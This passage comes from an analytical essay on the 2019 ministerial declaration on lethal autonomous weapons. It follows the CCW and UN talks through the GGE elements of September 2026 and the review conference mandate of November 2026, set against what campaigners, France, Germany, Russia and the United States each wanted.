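It was also unclear what Germany wanted to ban. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, had told a Bundestag subcommittee on 6 November that German policy was contradictory. He explained in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“* (Altmann, 2019) that the defence ministry still used a 2014 definition, which covered only weapons that could learn and were designed mainly to use lethal force against people. It excluded weapons designed to attack tanks,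 even if there were soldiers inside. The definition Germany presented in Geneva in 2018 added self-awareness as a requirement. Altmann thought that within five to ten years states could deploy many weapons that chose and attacked targets without any of these abilities. A ban based on the German definition would not cover them.

Altmann also thought the Geneva talks had focused too much on IHL and neglected the danger of war. If two fleets of autonomous weapons watched each other at close range in a crisis, their owners would have to program them to react within seconds. A reflection of the sun that looked like a missile launch could then start a war that neither side wanted. The ministers mentioned "peace and stability" in their opening paragraph on arms control, but the principles they promoted do not address this danger.

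Campaigners saw the November outcome very differently from Maas. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Alarm bells ring on killer robots* reported that states had agreed to continue talking "but little else". Acheson (2019) wrote in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?*, for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, that the results reflected the "lowest common denominator". LeGrone (2019) emphasised in *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW*, a short Arms Control Association news item, that governments could not agree to begin a formal process towards a legal instrument.

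German officials continued to give the Alliance a lot of credit. In October 2020 Niels Annen, a minister of state at the Foreign Office, said "the Alliance's 'Eleven Principles on LAWS'" had become the basis of negotiations in Geneva. In *Boosting International Cooperation*, Annen (2020) presented this as one of the Alliance's results. But the GGE had written the principles, and Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin show that the first ten had already shaped the group's agenda in 2019, before the Alliance's first ministerial meeting. The GGE also had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

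### The principles as a stepping stone

The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's paper of January 2021 was more favourable to the declaration, although its six authors also wanted a treaty. They included Matilda Byrne, who coordinated the Australian branch of the Campaign, and Ryan Gariepy, co-founder of Clearpath Robotics. Bolton and colleagues shared several of the earlier criticisms, including the omission of human rights, but they considered the principles the most widely agreed framework available and described them as a stepping stone to a binding agreement.

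Their case rests on principles (b), (c) and (d). In the workshops behind the paper, a "significant majority" of participants thought that a good-faith reading of these three required progress towards a treaty on meaningful human control over individual attacks. The reasoning seems to be that people cannot stay responsible for force, or ensure it is lawful, unless they can control it. This is a reasonable argument about what the principles ought to imply, but it does not show that governments agreed. The United States, which had endorsed the principles, plainly did not. According to Lehmann, even the workshop participants disagreed about the principles' meaning and value, but all of them, including Annen and another German official, agreed that the principles could not be an end in themselves.

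Bolton and colleagues described what a stronger agreement should contain. An operator would supervise each attack in real time, with enough time to decide and the ability to switch the weapon off. There might have to be at least one operator for every weapon. Missile defences could still work autonomously if a person supervised them continuously and they also had a routine mode that required human confirmation before firing. For wording on rights, Bolton and colleagues looked to the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. They argued that using violent force against someone certainly has the kind of significant effect the law covers.

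Some arms-control advocates thought the Alliance had helped by making the principles more visible politically, and wanted its members to lead negotiations on a new CCW protocol. They saw potential in the 20 supporting countries that also backed a ban. That number looks rather high, since it would be two-thirds of the 30 states that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed as backing a ban in October 2019, which included China, Cuba, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Even if correct, it shows only that the two positions were compatible. The Campaign added only Namibia to its list between the declaration and the end of 2019, and nothing indicates that the declaration influenced Namibia's decision.

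A new protocol would also need consensus, and Bolton and colleagues acknowledged that this gave the most intransigent states a veto. They suggested that more ambitious governments might in time turn to the General Assembly or negotiate a separate treaty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was more impatient. "Sometimes things must fail for progress to be made", it wrote in *Defending multilateralism in 2019* (2019), citing the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions that states had negotiated after the CCW fell short. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin cautioned that a separate process would need a state willing to lead and pay for it, and they could not see which state would. Pletsch thought Germany could lead if it was prepared to leave the Geneva talks behind.

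## What became of its aims, November 2019 to November 2026

In the declaration, ministers asked states to promote the eleven principles and to help develop a normative and operational framework in Geneva. The CCW states adopted the principles seven weeks later, but the framework has taken much longer. In November 2026 governments agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

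### The November 2019 decision and the Berlin Forum

On 15 November 2019 the CCW states adopted the principles at their annual meeting and extended the GGE's work to 2021. Under the new mandate, the group was to make recommendations on the "clarification, consideration and development" of aspects of the framework. The agreed text now included the word "development", as the ministers in New York had wanted. The GGE had left it in brackets in August. But the CCW states still did not choose between a treaty and guidelines.

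It is hard to tell how much the declaration contributed. Maas thanked its supporters afterwards, but the GGE had already recommended the principles and drafted the new mandate in August, before any minister signed. The states most likely to object in November do not seem to have signed the declaration. It may have encouraged its supporters, but the decision would probably have been much the same without it.

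The link is much clearer for the Berlin Forum, which Maas convened online in early April 2020 "within the framework of the Alliance for Multilateralism". The German Federal Foreign Office's *Forum on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020) reports that 63 countries took part, many of them members of the Alliance. Maas also invited experts from industry, the military and civil society. The forum's aims matched both requests in the declaration: to make the guiding principles more concrete, and to help the talks towards a normative framework.

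More countries took part than had sent ministers to the New York meeting, so the German government kept a large group talking during the pandemic. But the forum could not make decisions for the CCW, and the ministry reported no agreement from it. The ministry also wrongly described the principles as "binding".

Germany planned another conference, on arms control and new technologies, for 6 November 2020. It followed up a conference Maas had hosted in March 2019, before he and Le Drian announced the Alliance, so it did not result from the declaration.

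The Alliance seems to have done very little on LAWS after the forum, although Annen still listed the principles among its results in October 2020. Nothing indicates that the Alliance held another meeting or issued another statement on these weapons. France and Germany stayed active in Geneva, but under their own names or with other groups of states. Because the Alliance had no charter or fixed membership, nobody was obliged to continue its initiatives.

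### Beyond the principles, 2021 to 2025

The 2021 deadline passed without a framework. At the CCW review conference that December, Switzerland, speaking for sixteen states, said that the conclusion of the GGE's work had "disappointed us deeply" (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2021). The states credited the group with progress on "framing issues", including the endorsement of the principles, which they evidently regarded as groundwork for something more substantial. Of the five governments known to have endorsed the 2019 declaration, Chile, Germany and Mexico joined this statement, while Canada and France did not. The conference gave the GGE a mandate for further work and included some language on LAWS in its own final declaration.

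From 2023 governments also took the subject to the General Assembly, where every UN member can take part and no single state can block a resolution. Atlas of Wars reported that the Assembly's disarmament committee had adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in which states stressed the "urgent need" to address the concerns these weapons raise. Italian campaigners welcomed the vote because they thought it opened the way to a new international norm, which was a more ambitious aim than spreading eleven principles that states had already accepted.

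A later resolution, 79/62, led to consultations among UN members. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE from 2024, briefed the delegates and welcomed those new to the process, according to the text of his speech, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The ministers of 2019 also wanted to reach countries outside the CCW when they encouraged "worldwide application" of the principles. But their declaration directed work on the framework to the GGE, and nothing suggests that it prompted the Assembly to act.

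In Geneva in November 2023, the CCW states gave the GGE a more specific mandate, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (reproduced in United Nations, 2025). These would be elements such as a description of the weapons covered and rules on their use. The mandate added "without prejudging its nature", so delegates could draft the elements without agreeing whether they would end up in a treaty or in guidelines. The "rolling text" was a draft that In den Bosch supplied and revised as the talks went on.

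In September 2025 Brazil delivered a joint statement for 42 states, including France and Germany. The states acknowledged that the rolling text was still "a work in progress" but considered it a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument", and said they were ready to begin negotiating within the CCW. They submitted the statement again at the annual meeting that November. A year later the number of supporters had passed 70, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports.

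France's position had changed considerably since April 2018, when it rejected negotiations on new law. Germany's had changed too, since it had long declared a ban as its goal but had not backed treaty negotiations in Geneva. Still, an "instrument" need not be a treaty, so the statement committed neither government to binding rules. The change is also hard to connect with the 2019 declaration, because Brazil led the group of 42, six years had passed, and the statement concerned a draft that had not existed in 2019.

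### The elements of September 2026

The GGE's mandate ran until September 2026. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in March that in den Bosch considered progress urgent. In August the UN and the Red Cross said in a joint appeal that the risks had "intensified" and that the November review conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

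The weapons were also a more immediate problem than in 2019, when the ministers addressed only future systems. Reuters noted in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) that combatants had used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. These weapons were not necessarily all autonomous. According to activists, drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widely used.

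On 4 September the GGE adopted its report by consensus, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The following week, In den Bosch presented the report at a preparatory meeting for the review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, is the fullest account of what governments thought they had agreed, though its wording is not always reliable.

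The experts had agreed on a "characterization" of LAWS, the closest governments had come to a common definition. They affirmed that IHL applies and set out related prohibitions and regulations. They also required "control" and "human judgment" to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and gave some explanation of how people exercise both. Other elements covered accountability and reducing risks throughout a weapon's life, including a requirement that users can understand the weapon's likely effects in different circumstances.

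The elements go further than the 2019 principles, which required no particular degree of human control. The United States, which had objected to "human control" as a stand-alone phrase in 2019, now praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment as critical advances. But the elements do not amount to the meaningful human control that campaigners wanted. Italy pointed out that people may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly", and Panama regretted that the experts had dropped practical guidance on applying them.

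India was the only main speaker to link the new elements explicitly to the principles, saying that the elements "build upon and concretize" the principles. The elements fit the ministers' request in their declaration for "further elaboration and expansion" of the principles. However, the GGE was carrying out its 2023 mandate, and it would have had the principles to build on even without the declaration.

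Many supporters of a treaty were disappointed with the details. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, and it called the result "quite below our expectations". Switzerland also regretted losing elements it considered central. The GGE recommended that the review conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", the same reservation that had made it easy for governments to accept the principles in 2019. The Red Cross continued to call for binding rules and warned that "unconstrained development and use" of autonomous weapons raised serious legal, ethical and humanitarian problems, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

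France was more satisfied. Its delegate described the elements as a clear structure for a future instrument, with prohibitions on some systems and regulation of others. He listed several matters still needing expert work, including legal reviews of modified systems. A weapon whose software changes after its review may no longer behave as the lawyers assessed. France also wanted to discuss limits on a system's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. It would accept a mandate to negotiate an instrument, but said it would work towards any mandate that could command consensus.

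Russia also welcomed the report, but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that human control was important for compliance with IHL and wanted each state to decide what form that control should take. It thought the GGE should remain a forum for discussion. The American delegate did not reject an instrument outright. The United States asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more meeting time and expert subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply IHL to these weapons, an idea similar to the confidence-building measures in the Franco-German plan of 2017.

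### The review conference of November 2026

On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland, including France and Germany, called on the review conference to adopt a strict negotiating mandate, according to *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report. They proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Because a protocol would be binding, this was a much firmer request than the one the 42 states had made a year earlier. The United Kingdom did not support it, and the United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with IHL.

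France and Germany supported the effort but did not lead it. The Associated Press names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the countries that proposed negotiations before the conference. Judging from a remark by Panama's delegate in September, however, France and Germany had submitted a working paper with Belgium and Singapore on ways to proceed. None of this was done in the Alliance's name.

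The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, chaired by the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. Midway through the week, the Campaign's successor organisation, Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Reuters put the figure at about 100. The 29 states on the Campaign's September 2019 list had individually called for a ban, a narrower position than support for binding rules, so comparing 29 with 98 does not show how much support for a ban grew.

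*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of his information comes from hallway conversations about closed meetings. By Thursday evening, he writes, delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposed mandate in brackets. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with the 2023 mandate's "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

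Supporters of a treaty then gave way in stages. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", which Løvold says nobody seemed to understand, since the CCW is already a framework to which states add protocols. Later drafts provided for an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to negotiating and to mentioning prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

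The CCW states therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This falls short of a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but it goes further than the GGE's 2023 mandate, which only allowed experts to formulate elements of an instrument. They are now supposed to produce the instrument itself by 2028. Its legal status is as uncertain as that of the "normative and operational framework" in the 2019 declaration, and any state can still prevent it from becoming a protocol.

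In its English release, which Ziegler (2026) reposted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, the Swiss foreign ministry gave the mandate as "to begin drafting an instrument" and called this a significant step forward for humanitarian disarmament. According to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), the ministry acknowledged that the consensus rule had prevented agreement on the binding instrument that most states wanted, and said that the legal form would become clear only at the end of the negotiations. Switzerland had an interest in a favourable reading, since its ambassador had chaired the conference and worked on the compromise with his Peruvian colleague, Elmer Schialer Salcedo.

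The outcome was close to what France had been prepared to accept in September but well short of what France and Germany requested in October. Russia kept negotiations and prohibitions out of the mandate, but it agreed to work on an instrument after arguing that no new restrictions were necessary. The United States got the multi-year process it had asked for without committing to binding rules.

The Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) that Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk because armies were already deploying the technology. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", but accepted that it could be viewed positively or negatively. António Guterres, the secretary-general,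 had hoped for a legally binding deal by the end of 2026.

On 18 November, before the final bargaining, the International Committee of the Red Cross warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states must act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The central instruction of the mandate that states adopted three days later does not require such control. Whether the instrument will require it depends on the next two years of talks.

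Some campaigners had already lost patience with the CCW. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to act outside it. South Africa, which also wanted treaty negotiations, had argued in September against moving the talks outside the convention because it feared separate processes would deepen divisions between governments.
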